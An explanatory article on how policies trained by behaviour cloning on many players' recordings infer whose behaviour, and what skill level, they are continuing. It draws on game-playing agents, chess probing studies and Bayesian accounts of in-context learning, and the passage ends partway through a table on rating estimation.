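# How policies that imitate many people infer whose behaviour they are continuing, and at what skill

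## What is a history-conditioned policy, and whose behaviour does it copy?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each action an agent could take next. A common way to build one is to record people doing a task and train the network to predict their actions. If all the recordings come from one person, the network approximates that person's behaviour. Large collections come from many people with different habits and very different levels of skill. Whom the network imitates then depends largely on how much of the past it receives as input.

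If several thousand people play a game while a program records their screens and key presses, each person is a demonstrator, and each continuous run of play, such as one attempt from the starting point until the player quits, is an episode. For each recorded moment, the network receives what was on the player's screen and outputs a probability for every possible key press. Training then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the key the player actually pressed. This is called behaviour cloning. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in the usual way, as supervised learning on pairs of observations and actions from expert demonstrations, but the procedure doesn't require experts. Training improves only the accuracy of the prediction, so if most players who reach a certain pit fall into it, a network that predicts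 the fall is more accurate than one that predicts a clean jump.

To make the finished network play, a program draws an action according to the network's probabilities, sends it to the game, feeds the new screen to the network and repeats.

### With and without a past

A memoryless policy receives only the present state, such as the current screen. Suppose 70% of the players who reach a certain kind of ledge are novices, who jump too early 80% of the time, and the rest are experts, who jump too early 10% of the time. From the screen alone, the most accurate estimate of the probability of an early jump is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. An agent that samples its actions from this estimate jumps too early at 59% of such ledges, which matches neither group, and a clean jump at the first ledge doesn't change the probability at the second.

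A history-conditioned policy also receives the observations, and in some designs the actions, from earlier in the episode. Ten clean jumps in a row almost never come from a novice, so the most accurate prediction at the eleventh ledge is close to the experts' 10%. The prediction of a network that has learned to use its history will move towards that figure.

The distinction between the two kinds is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because the present state can contain evidence of the past. For example, a single screenshot can show a character in rare armour, which probably means the player is capable.

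Designers mostly add history to supply information missing from the current observation. A game screen, for example, shows only what is in front of the character. Deng and colleagues note that policies in such partly visible worlds often take all past observations as input instead of just the current one. The network can use these to work out what is behind the character and what the player was on the way to do. Past observations also contain evidence about who is playing, whether or not the designers intended to include it.

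### Training data from video without controls

Video of people playing games is abundant, but it usually shows only the screen, and recordings that include key presses are scarce. The standard solution is a second network, called an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the player's inputs from the video. For example, if the view swings left between two frames, the player probably moved the mouse left.

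OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) established the method at scale in the building game Minecraft. The team first paid contractors to play while a program logged their inputs, and used 1,962 hours of this play to train the inverse dynamics model. This model's task is easier than a policy's because it can use frames from after the action as well as before it. It identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy on contractor play held back from training. The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, filtered it to about 70,000 hours of clean footage, labelled the actions in it with the inverse dynamics model and trained a policy on the result by ordinary behaviour cloning.

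VPT copies the people who made its online training videos, and nobody measured how well they played. People who make guides for beginners are often good at the game, so the search terms, which included "minecraft survival for noobs" and "minecraft beginners guide", don't show that the players were novices. The contractors influenced the policy only through the labels.

VPT's policy processes video in 6.4-second clips (128 frames at 20 frames per second) and can also use stored activations from earlier clips of the same video. Its input contains past frames but no past actions, although the frames still provide information about those actions because their effects appear on screen a moment later. Baker and colleagues kept the policy's memory intact when its character died and reappeared, so that the death could influence what it did next.

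In an hour of play, the policy made 0.19 crafting tables on average, against 5.44 for the contractors. The policy may have been imitating a beginner, or it may have lacked the ability to do better, and these figures cannot distinguish the two. Another experiment suggests that the mix of demonstrations itself matters. Baker and colleagues trained the policy a little longer on a subset of the same web videos, the opening minutes of fresh games, and it then made 2.5 times as many crafting tables. The subset contained no footage that was new to the policy, but it was selected by phase of the game, not by kind of player.

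Deng and colleagues later ran a VPT model over long recordings and marked the moments when its prediction error jumped well above the running average. They reasoned that a player who keeps doing one thing becomes easy to predict, so a surprising action probably marks a switch to another. Cutting the training videos at these points improved two existing instruction-following agents by an average of 63.7% and 52.1% on short Minecraft tasks. This is decent evidence that such a network uses the history to infer what the player is currently doing, but it doesn't show whether the network also infers how good the player is.

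*Pixels to Keys* (2026) lists reasons why a player's controls are hard to infer from video: some actions take effect late, different actions can look the same, and some leave hardly any visible trace, as when a driver steers while pressed against a wall. Clumsy players probably spend more time pressed against walls, so the inferred labels may be least accurate for the behaviour that would identify them as clumsy.

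### Newer policies and how much past they receive

Two open game-playing policies published in January 2026 use history in nearly opposite ways. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained a policy called Pixels2Play, or P2P, on more than 40 games. They recorded the controls directly, so the main dataset needed no inferred labels. P2P receives the last 200 frames (ten seconds) and the past actions. Yue and colleagues included the actions because the policy then held keys down over several frames, as people do. Including them carries a known risk that the network learns to copy its previous action and makes too little use of the picture, but they report that larger networks and more data reduce this tendency.

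During training, the past actions in P2P's input are a person's. During play they are the policy's own.

P2P's data also comes from a narrower group of players than VPT's. Yue and colleagues recruited experienced players and ran a small action-prediction model over the recordings to flag unlikely play for human inspection. This filtering should remove much of the variation in skill, which makes P2P poorly suited to studying imitation of novices.

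*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearly memoryless game-playing policy built at the chip maker NVIDIA. The policy receives a single frame and produces 16 actions at a time, even though the players it copies should vary widely in skill. Its training videos show a small picture of the controller with the pressed buttons lit up. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, began displaying this picture, and the practice has spread to casual players. A network read the buttons off the picture to label the videos, and the team then masked the picture so that the policy couldn't read the answers from it during training. Magne and colleagues tried longer histories and found no benefit. They suggest this is probably because the opening view of an action game already gives enough context. However, they measured success at tasks, and a longer history could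 make the play more like one particular person's without changing that score.

*Cortex* (Malyshau, 2026) reports a smaller comparison in the shooter Quake. Its policy receives four frames spanning 300 milliseconds and no past actions. Adding a simple action history made the network better at predicting recorded play but not consistently better at playing. A policy that predicts well from human histories may therefore not play well when the history contains its own actions.

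| Policy | Recorded play | Demonstrators | Past that the policy receives | Past actions as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, by Baker and colleagues | About 70,000 hours, Minecraft | Makers of online videos, skill unmeasured | 6.4-second clips plus stored activations from earlier clips | No |
| P2P, by Yue and colleagues | Over 8,300 hours, more than 40 games | Experienced players, with quality checks | 10 seconds | Yes |
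| NitroGen, by Magne and colleagues | 40,000 hours, over 1,000 games | 818 video creators, expert and casual | Current frame only | No |
| Cortex, by Malyshau | About 475 hours, Quake | The Quake players in P2P's data | 0.3 seconds | No |

Histories are getting longer. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent, trained on over 10,000 hours of play in 134 games, that combines the last 24 seconds with a coarser memory of several minutes. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours. Outside games, the company Standard Intelligence trained a computer-operating model on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings, labelled by an inverse dynamics model as in VPT. Its report, *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, states that almost two hours of video fit into one million tokens, the units of the model's input. Two hours of work contain far more evidence about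 the person than ten seconds of play, which may include one mistake or none.

The pool of demonstrators is also growing. The AI firm General Intuition gets its data from Medal, a service for saving game clips. Medal has more than 17 million monthly players, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026), and uploads are on course for three billion clips a year. People presumably save their successes and funniest failures more often than their ordinary play, so a policy that imitates these clips copies a selection of moments as well as a selection of players.

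Few studies directly test whom these policies imitate. Baker and colleagues counted the items that VPT's agent collected, and Yue and colleagues had judges count collisions with walls, missed targets and other faults. Counts like these measure how well an agent plays, but we cannot tell from them whether it plays consistently like a 30th-percentile player or alternates between playing like an expert and playing like a beginner.

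### Why chess is the best-measured case

Unlike the video datasets, chess game records include every move the players made, and nearly every player on a large chess site has a rating. Baker and colleagues list chess, Go and StarCraft among the few settings where large datasets with recorded actions already existed.

The classic rating is the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo, and many sites use close relatives of it. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

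expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 1,900 has an expected score of about 0.91 against one rated 1,500. After the game, each player's rating changes by the difference between their actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant that is often between 10 and 40. If the 1,500 player draws and the constant is 20, their rating rises by 20 × (0.5 − 0.09), or about 8 points. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so a 1,500 on one site need not represent the same skill as a 1,500 on another.

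Because the games come with player ratings, a researcher can check whether a policy's predictions change with the strength of the player, and can measure the policy's own playing strength. Chess also makes it easier to tell why a longer history improves predictions. In Minecraft, a longer history reveals both hidden parts of the world and information about the player. In chess, the board already shows everything the rules require for choosing a move, apart from details such as the right to castle and the count of repeated positions. If earlier moves still improve the prediction of the next one, most of the improvement must come from what they reveal about the players, such as their strength, style and plans.

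### From predicting people to acting in their place

A network that only predicts can keep revising its estimate of the player without harm, because its predictions don't affect what the player does. Once the network acts, its output becomes part of the history it uses for its next prediction. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can predict an expert's actions very well and still draw false conclusions when it chooses the actions itself and then treats them as if the expert had chosen them.

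Does a policy that has learned from many people behave like one person throughout an episode, with one level of skill and one set of habits, or does it drift between demonstrators? If it blunders early, perhaps just because of an unlucky random draw, can that blunder in its history serve as evidence of a weak player and lead the policy to keep playing like one, even though it has also learned to play well?

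## How does predicting the next action become a guess about who is acting?

Suppose that novices and experts both supplied the recordings, and that nobody labelled which episode came from whom. The most accurate prediction of the next action is then a weighted average of what a novice and an expert would do, and the weights depend on the history. For any number of types of demonstrator, the formula is

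P(a | h) = Σ_z p(z | h) × π_z(a | s)

Here s is the current state, h is the history up to and including s, and a is a possible next action. A type of demonstrator is written z, and π_z(a | s) is the probability that someone of type z takes action a in state s. The weight p(z | h), called the posterior over demonstrators, is the probability that the person playing is of type z, given the episode so far. Σ_z means a sum over all types.

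A type can be as broad as "novice" or as narrow as one particular player. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that language models may use types between these extremes, grouping authors with shared features into personas. The formula assumes that a player of a given type chooses based only on the present state, but real players follow plans. We can account for this by letting π_z depend on the whole history, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

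Each new action changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of a type is its old weight times the probability that this type would have taken the action, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1:

p(z | h, a) = p(z | h) × π_z(a | s) / Σ_y p(y | h) × π_y(a | s)

The sum in the denominator runs over all types y. An action that every type takes equally often does not change the weights. The game state that follows adds no further evidence about the player, as long as the game responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it. A policy such as VPT, which receives no past actions, gets its evidence about the action from the new frame.

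### One blunder against twelve clean moves

In this made-up example, experts blunder on 2% of their moves and novices on 20%, whatever the position, and each group played half of the recorded games. Before the first move, experts and novices each have a weight of 50%, so the best estimate of the probability of a blunder is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 11%.

With two types, odds are easier to follow than probabilities. The odds of "novice" against "expert" start at 1 to 1. A blunder multiplies the odds of "novice" by 0.20 / 0.02 = 10, while a clean move multiplies the odds of "expert" by only 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225. These multipliers are likelihood ratios. If the first move is a blunder, the odds become 10 to 1 and the posterior probability of "novice" is 10/11, or about 91%. The estimated probability of a blunder on the next move rises to 0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.02, or about 18%.

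The player needs about twelve clean moves to outweigh this factor of 10. Eleven multiply the odds of "expert" by 9.3, and twelve multiply them by 11.4.

| Moves so far | Probability that the player is a novice | Probability that the next move is a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 11% |
| 1 blunder | 91% | 18% |
| 1 blunder, 5 clean moves | 78% | 16% |
| 1 blunder, 12 clean moves | 47% | 10% |
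| 2 blunders | 99% | 20% |
| 12 clean moves | 8% | 3% |

The order of the moves doesn't matter here, because the blunder rates are fixed. One blunder in thirteen moves gives 47% wherever it falls.

A clean move is weak evidence of an expert because novices also play clean moves most of the time. The posterior for "expert" still becomes high when a real expert is playing, since experts play 49 clean moves for every blunder and twelve are enough to offset one. A policy that plays its own moves may blunder at a rate between the expert's 2% and the novice's 20%, and that rate determines whether its history favours "expert" or "novice".

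Nobody has to build Bayes' rule into the network, because the same figures come from counting games. Of 1,000 recorded games, experts played 500 and novices 500. On the first move, 10 experts and 100 novices blunder. In those 110 games, about 20 players, or 18%, blunder again on the second move, and nearly all of them are novices. A network that predicts an 18% chance of a second blunder after an opening blunder has matched a frequency in its training data.

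In real games, each move has its own likelihood ratio, which is its probability at one skill level divided by its probability at another. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes networks that predict human moves at a chosen skill level, such as Maia for chess and KataGo HumanSL for Go, and notes that they also give the probability of a given move at that level. An obvious recapture will have a ratio near 1. A quiet move that only strong players find could be far better evidence of skill than the 1.225 in the example, which gives all clean moves the same ratio.

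### Why minimising prediction error leads to the formula

Behaviour cloning usually measures error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the action the person took. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. It is 1 bit if the network gave that action a probability of 50%, and 2 bits if it gave 25%.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that when training sequences come from many different sources, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is a weighted mixture of all the sources. Each source's weight starts as its share of the training data. As more of a sequence is observed, the weight becomes the posterior probability that the source produced it, so the best predictor adapts during each sequence.

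When a network's prediction differs from the Bayesian one, its expected extra loss is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use this quantity to evaluate trained networks. It is zero only where the predictions agree. In the worked example, a network that ignores the history and still predicts 11% after an opening blunder has an average extra loss of 0.034 bits on the next move. This loss is small, and a network may learn a good deal else about a game before it learns to avoid it.

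A predictor without labels also loses little compared with one that knows the demonstrator's type from the start. According to the 2019 analysis by Ortega and colleagues, its total extra loss over an episode is at most the logarithm of 1 divided by that type's share of the data. This limit is 1 bit for a type that makes up half the data and 6.6 bits for one that makes up 1%, however long the episode. The predictions converge to those of the true type, but the posterior may not settle on that type, because training doesn't reward the network for telling apart two players who act identically.

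*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives two conditions for a real network to reach the ideal described so far: the network must be able to express the best predictor, and training must fully converge. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to demonstrators in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model trained on a variety of agents correctly learns that an agent's present actions are evidence about which agent is acting, and so about what that agent will do later.

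### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on a very small scale, with authors in place of players. The authors write an invented encyclopedia about a world that consists of simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals". A-type and B-type authors believe different sets of propositions, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists things that its single author believes.

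Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network (an LSTM) to predict how they continue. The articles contained no information about their authors. Andreas then fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal state at the fifth token of new articles, and this classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy.

That is probably close to the best possible result. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is a whole proposition, an O-type author would draw all of the first five propositions from the same set in 1 article out of 16. Even a perfect reader would take that author for an A or a B, so the highest possible accuracy would be 97.9%.

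The internal state also influenced what the network wrote. When Andreas started it from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. When he started it normally, 31% of its articles fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the training data. These results don't show whether sampling also yields one consistent person in richer settings.

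Skill is harder to infer than these authors' beliefs. One proposition that only B-type authors believe is enough to rule out an A-type author, but even an expert can blunder. Andreas also describes an experiment on real text. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One neuron predicted whether a film review was positive with 92% accuracy, and setting it by hand changed the sentiment of the reviews that the network wrote. This shows that a network can infer an author's opinion from real writing, but not that it can infer the author's ability.

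### Inferring what kind of agent is moving

An older experiment, closer to the case of players in a game, comes from *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), which trained a network to predict the behaviour of artificial agents on an 11-by-11 grid. In the simplest version, each agent chose randomly among five actions, with its own fixed probabilities. The network saw up to ten of an agent's earlier actions, and its predictions closely matched the exact Bayesian answer. It also learned to handle a mixture of two populations, one highly predictable and one erratic.

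In another version the agents collected objects. Most would walk a long way for their favourite, but 20% were penalised so heavily for each step that they generally took whatever was nearest. If an agent had made a long detour for one object, the network predicted that the agent would go for the same object again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network's predictions remained less certain, because an agent that avoids walking and an agent that likes that object would both have done this. Like the blunder in the worked example, the detour is an action that one type of agent hardly ever takes.

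Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that were themselves trained neural networks. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The predicting network learned to distinguish the three types without labels. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

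This is good evidence that predicting actions can be enough to make a network sort agents by type. However, the network had a separate component for summarising an agent's earlier episodes. A policy trained by ordinary behaviour cloning has no such component, so it must infer the agent's type from the current episode, using the same network that it uses to track the game.

### Sequence prediction as implicit Bayesian inference

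Researchers have used the same mathematics to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suppose that every training document has a hidden concept, which takes the place of the demonstrator's type in the formula. One such concept is the format of a short biography, in which a nationality tends to follow a name. A model that infers the concept can continue the document better. Given a list of famous people and their nationalities, it can infer the same concept and supply the next person's nationality.

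Such a list looks unlike any normal document, since real biographies don't jump from one person to another after a few words. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the odd format takes away. A similar condition may matter for policies, because an agent's own play can look unlike that of anyone in the recordings. The proof assumes that the model fits its training data exactly. In experiments on an artificial dataset, both LSTMs and transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned from such examples, and this ability depended heavily on the hidden concepts in the training data.

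Feder and Urbanke measured how close a trained network comes to the exact answer. They trained a small transformer on sequences of coin flips, where each coin came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time. This setup is almost the same as the novice and expert example. The transformer matched the Bayesian prediction at every length. Over 256 flips, it saved 2.293 bits compared with a transformer trained on coins of every possible bias, close to the Bayesian figure of 2.290. It had therefore learned which kinds of coin exist as well as how to update on the flips.

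A low loss doesn't prove that a network computes a posterior, as Feder and Urbanke themselves say. Two other studies looked for more direct signs:

- *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports on a transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The correct probabilities of the three states could be recovered from its activations by a linear map.
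- Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with exact Bayesian agents on prediction and gambling tasks. They found that one system could approximately simulate the other, which they took as a sign of similar computational structure and not only similar behaviour.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, study a model's posterior without access to its activations. Different posteriors can lead to the same prediction. At the first move of the worked example, a forecast of 11% fits an even mix of novices and experts, but it would equally fit a population in which everyone blunders on 11% of moves. Aswadi and colleagues therefore let the model generate many long continuations and measure each one. An ideal policy trained on the novices and experts would produce some continuations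 with about 2% blunders and others with about 20%, instead of 11% in all of them. When they tested a model of coin flips, the spread of results was close to that of the exact posterior.

### Where trained networks depart from the ideal

The clearest departure concerns which demonstrators a network treats as possible. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on number sequences, each generated by a hidden linear rule from a finite list, and varied the length of the list. With up to about 64 rules, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian who considers only the rules on the list. It did well on those rules and badly on new ones.

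With longer lists of rules, the transformer began to depart from that behaviour. Past a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, more training brought it closer to the best predictor for the whole continuous range of rules, including rules it had never seen. It then failed to reach the lowest possible training loss, but did much better on new cases.

If the result carries over to demonstrators, a policy trained on a few dozen players would treat a new player as one of them, while a policy trained on many thousands would place a new player on a continuous scale. The thresholds won't carry over, because Raventós and colleagues found that they change with the complexity of the rules, the size of the network and the regularisation.

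Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising the list gives a lower training loss, but the solution becomes more complex as the list grows. At intermediate lengths, networks first behave as if any rule were possible, then switch to the memorised list with more training. Two policies trained on the same players for different lengths of time could therefore make different inferences about who is playing.

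A network can also fail because the evidence is too hard to extract. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, generated pairs of symbols either by adding a constant (wrapping round after 16) or by an arbitrary matching. When the symbols were ordinary numbers, a small transformer could infer which kind of source had produced the pairs. When the meaning of the symbols changed from sequence to sequence, it failed completely, even though each sequence began with a key to their order, and a network 112 times larger did no better. The small transformer had no such trouble with rules that are visible without arithmetic, such as symbols that always swap in pairs.

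Skill in chess may be partly difficult to infer, because many blunders look harmless until one calculates several moves ahead, and a network that can't distinguish a blunder from a sound sacrifice can't use the difference as evidence about the player. More capacity and training help in some cases. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests with hidden structure, two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the structure, while eight-layer transformers with four times as much training data came close to the optimum. In the regression experiments of *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), the gap to the Bayesian prediction also generally shrank with more training and longer inputs.

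A model that closely matches the ideal Bayesian predictor can still do badly when that predictor's assumptions are false. Feder and Urbanke changed the source partway through a sequence, which never happened in training. The transformer adjusted only as fast as a Bayesian predictor that assumes the source never changes. A policy trained only on episodes with one player of steady skill may be equally slow to adjust when the level of play suddenly improves.

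Large language models fit the theory less well than small networks trained on artificial data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested them for the martingale property, which says that a forecast should not drift on average as the model generates further data. In the worked example, the forecast starts at 11%, then rises to 18.4% after a blunder, which happens 11% of the time, or falls to 10.1% after a clean move, which happens 89% of the time. Weighted by those chances, the average is still 11%. Falck and colleagues found violations in three experiments and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. That rules out exact Bayesian updating, but a model can fail the test and still shift its predictions in the right direction after a blunder. For policies trained on people's play, the formula therefore gives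 a reason to expect the inference and a rough idea of its direction, but its speed and accuracy have to be measured.

### What a memoryless policy can still infer

A memoryless policy uses the same formula with p(z | s) in place of p(z | h), and p(z | s) can be far from the overall shares of novices and experts. Suppose that by move 15 of a chess game, 30% of novices have lost a piece for nothing, but only 5% of experts have. A position with such a piece missing is then six times as common among novices as among experts. The posterior probability of "novice" is 86%, and the estimated probability of a blunder on the next move is 17%, almost as high as when the history contains a blunder.

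A poor inventory late in a Minecraft game works in the same way. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega and colleagues similarly argue that a rich enough observation can reveal a hidden task by itself.

The current state is a less reliable record of how well someone has played than the history is. An empty inventory is normal in the first minute and a sign of weak play after an hour, but a single frame may not show how long the game has lasted. If both chess players have blundered away a knight, material is level and the position may look like one between two careful players. Still, removing the history from a policy's input leaves some evidence of an early blunder, because the lost piece is missing from the board.

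## What evidence shows that trained policies infer skill and identity, and how fast?

If a network trained to predict many people's actions learns to estimate who is acting, its activations should contain information about the player, and earlier moves should improve its predictions of later ones. Researchers have looked for both effects in chess. Neither test shows how quickly the estimate forms, so most of the evidence on speed comes from networks built specifically to rate or recognise players.

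### A probe for skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on transcripts of 16 million games from the chess website Lichess, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models learned only to predict the next character and had no access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The smaller model had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger had 16 layers and 50 million. Both are history-conditioned policies because their input is every move so far.

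Karvonen then trained a probe, a linear classifier like the one Andreas fitted to the encyclopedia network's internal state. The probe used the 512 numbers a layer produces to classify White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 88.6% on the smaller one.

The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained 16-layer network with random weights. Even a random network passes on much of its input in scrambled form, and a probe can pick up whatever crude signals survive, perhaps how often captures or checks occur in the text. Training raised the probe's accuracy by about 21 percentage points over this baseline. Measured against blind guessing, which would score 50% if the two groups are equally large, the gain would be about 40 points. The 21-point gain is still large, since it cut the probe's error rate from 30.7% to 9.5%.

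The task was fairly easy because the two groups are far apart in rating. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2050 has an expected score of about 0.95 against one rated 1550, and any other pairing across the groups is even more unequal. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports a mean Lichess rating of 1525, with 10% of players above 2000, so the probe had to separate roughly the weaker half of the site's players from the top tenth.

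Karvonen had first tried to predict the rating itself, with an average error of 150 points, against 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games were rated between 1550 and 1900, a range so narrow that even a poor estimator would have a small average error. So there is good evidence that the network separates weak players from strong ones, but much less that it can tell a 1700-rated player from a 1900-rated one.

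The probe used activations from moves 25 to 35, because Karvonen expected skill to be hard to predict early in a game. This seems reasonable, as players of very different strength can play the same memorised opening. However, the results cover only positions after at least 24 moves by each side, so they don't show whether the network's estimate of skill was nearly complete by move 12 or formed just before move 25.

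A probe can also find information that the network never uses, but this network probably does use its estimate of skill, since Karvonen could change its playing strength by adding a skill vector to its activations. Probes read skill most accurately at the last layer, and the board most accurately at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves while it estimates skill, then uses that estimate in choosing among the moves. The difference in layers is weak evidence for this, because skill probes on the untrained networks also improved with depth.

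Two later studies used networks that receive the player's rating as an input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes probes for chess concepts in the network Maia-2 at 11 skill settings, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that a higher rating shifts the important computation to later layers. Neither replicates Karvonen's result, because a network that receives the rating doesn't have to infer it.

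### Do earlier moves help when the rating is known?

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a game's history helps networks predict human moves in blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes, by varying how many past positions the networks received. Every network also received both players' ratings. The test set contained 884,049 positions and excluded opening moves, which a network can easily memorise, and moves made in time trouble.

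| Past positions in the input | Earlier moves by the player about to move | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 55.4% |
| 31 | 15 | 55.4% |

Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.1 points. The position changes after every move by either side, so seven past positions show four moves by the opponent and only three by the player whose next move the network has to predict.

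The gain from history was largest for weak players and shrank steadily as ratings rose. Monroe and colleagues think history probably helps by providing information about the player, which matters most for weak players because their moves are the least consistent. They also mention plans, which offer a rival explanation. For example, a knight's last two moves may show which of two squares it is heading for. The opponent's latest move could also matter if people tend to respond to whatever piece has just moved.

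The comparison between 7 and 31 positions favours the second explanation. Evidence about a player accumulates with every move, so fifteen moves should provide about five times as much as three. Evidence about a plan is mostly recent, because players finish their plans or drop them. Accuracy stopped rising, as we would expect if the useful information were only a few moves old. The network also already had the player's rating, and so a rough measure of their strength. History could still show how this player differs from others with the same rating, or that they were having a bad day, but three moves are very little evidence for either.

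The gain is concentrated among weak players, but either explanation could account for that. Weak players might differ more from each other, as the first explanation requires, or they might carry on with a simple plan whatever the opponent does. A small part of the gain may also come from the rules of chess, because past positions provide some information about castling rights and repeated positions, which the listed inputs don't include.

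Monroe and colleagues ran the test only on their smallest standard network, with 5 million parameters, which may not make good use of a long history. Every version also received the ratings, so the test can't show how much a policy without them would learn about skill from the same moves. Repeating the comparison without the rating inputs would show this. If the network infers skill from play, the version with 31 past positions should then outperform the version with seven.

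Another chess policy, Allie, has 355 million parameters and receives the whole game. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) report that it predicted 55.7% of moves on the same test set, hardly more than the small network given seven past positions. Its accuracy rises as a game goes on, probably because late positions are easier to predict rather than because Allie has learned more about the player. Zhang and colleagues saw the same rise across the models they compared, including Maia, which receives only the current position.

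### How many actions does it take to tell two people apart?

The speed of the inference depends mainly on how differently two people act in the same situations. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up from one action to the next. When a player of type z is acting and the alternative is type y, the average gain per action is

D(z, y) = E_s Σ_a π_z(a | s) × log₂(π_z(a | s) / π_y(a | s))

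Here E_s is the average over the states that z reaches. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two players, rather than between two predictors as before, and is measured in bits per action. An observer who starts with even odds needs to reach odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% sure which player is acting. This requires log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 bits of evidence, or roughly 4.25 / D actions on average.

The example with novices and experts shows the rough scale, again assuming that the observer looks only at whether each move is a blunder.

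| Player's blunder rate | Alternative's blunder rate | Bits per move | Moves until the observer is about 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.43 | 10 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.22 | 19 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003 | 1,480 |

Recognising a novice takes about half as many moves as recognising an expert, because blunders are stronger evidence than clean moves. Telling apart two players with blunder rates of 10% and 12% would take about 37 games of 40 moves each. When the rates are similar, halving the difference between them roughly quadruples the number of moves needed.

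The number of candidates matters much less than how similarly they play. Picking one player out of 2,844 with 95% certainty takes about 15.7 bits, less than four times as much as choosing between two, and doubling the number of candidates adds only one bit. Large pools are difficult because they contain many people who play almost alike.

Real moves contain far more information than whether they are blunders, because players also differ in their openings, in how readily they exchange pieces and in how long they think. So the calculation shows how the required number of moves grows, but we need experiments to find the actual number.

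### Estimating a rating from one game

In *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, Omori and Tadepalli (2024) trained a network to estimate both players' ratings from a single game. They used 1.2 million Lichess games and held back a fifth for testing. The table gives the average error in rating points.

| Type of game | Moves and clock times | Moves only | Guessing the mean rating |
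|---|---|---|---|
| All | 182 | 239 | 346 |
| Ultrabullet (under half a minute per player) | 186 | 269 | 250 |
| Bullet (under 3 minutes) | 182 | 274 | 340 |
| Blitz (under 8 minutes) | 183 | 244 | 378 |
| Rapid (under 25 minutes) | 182 | 207 | 305 |
| Classical (longer) | 151 | 185 | 246 |

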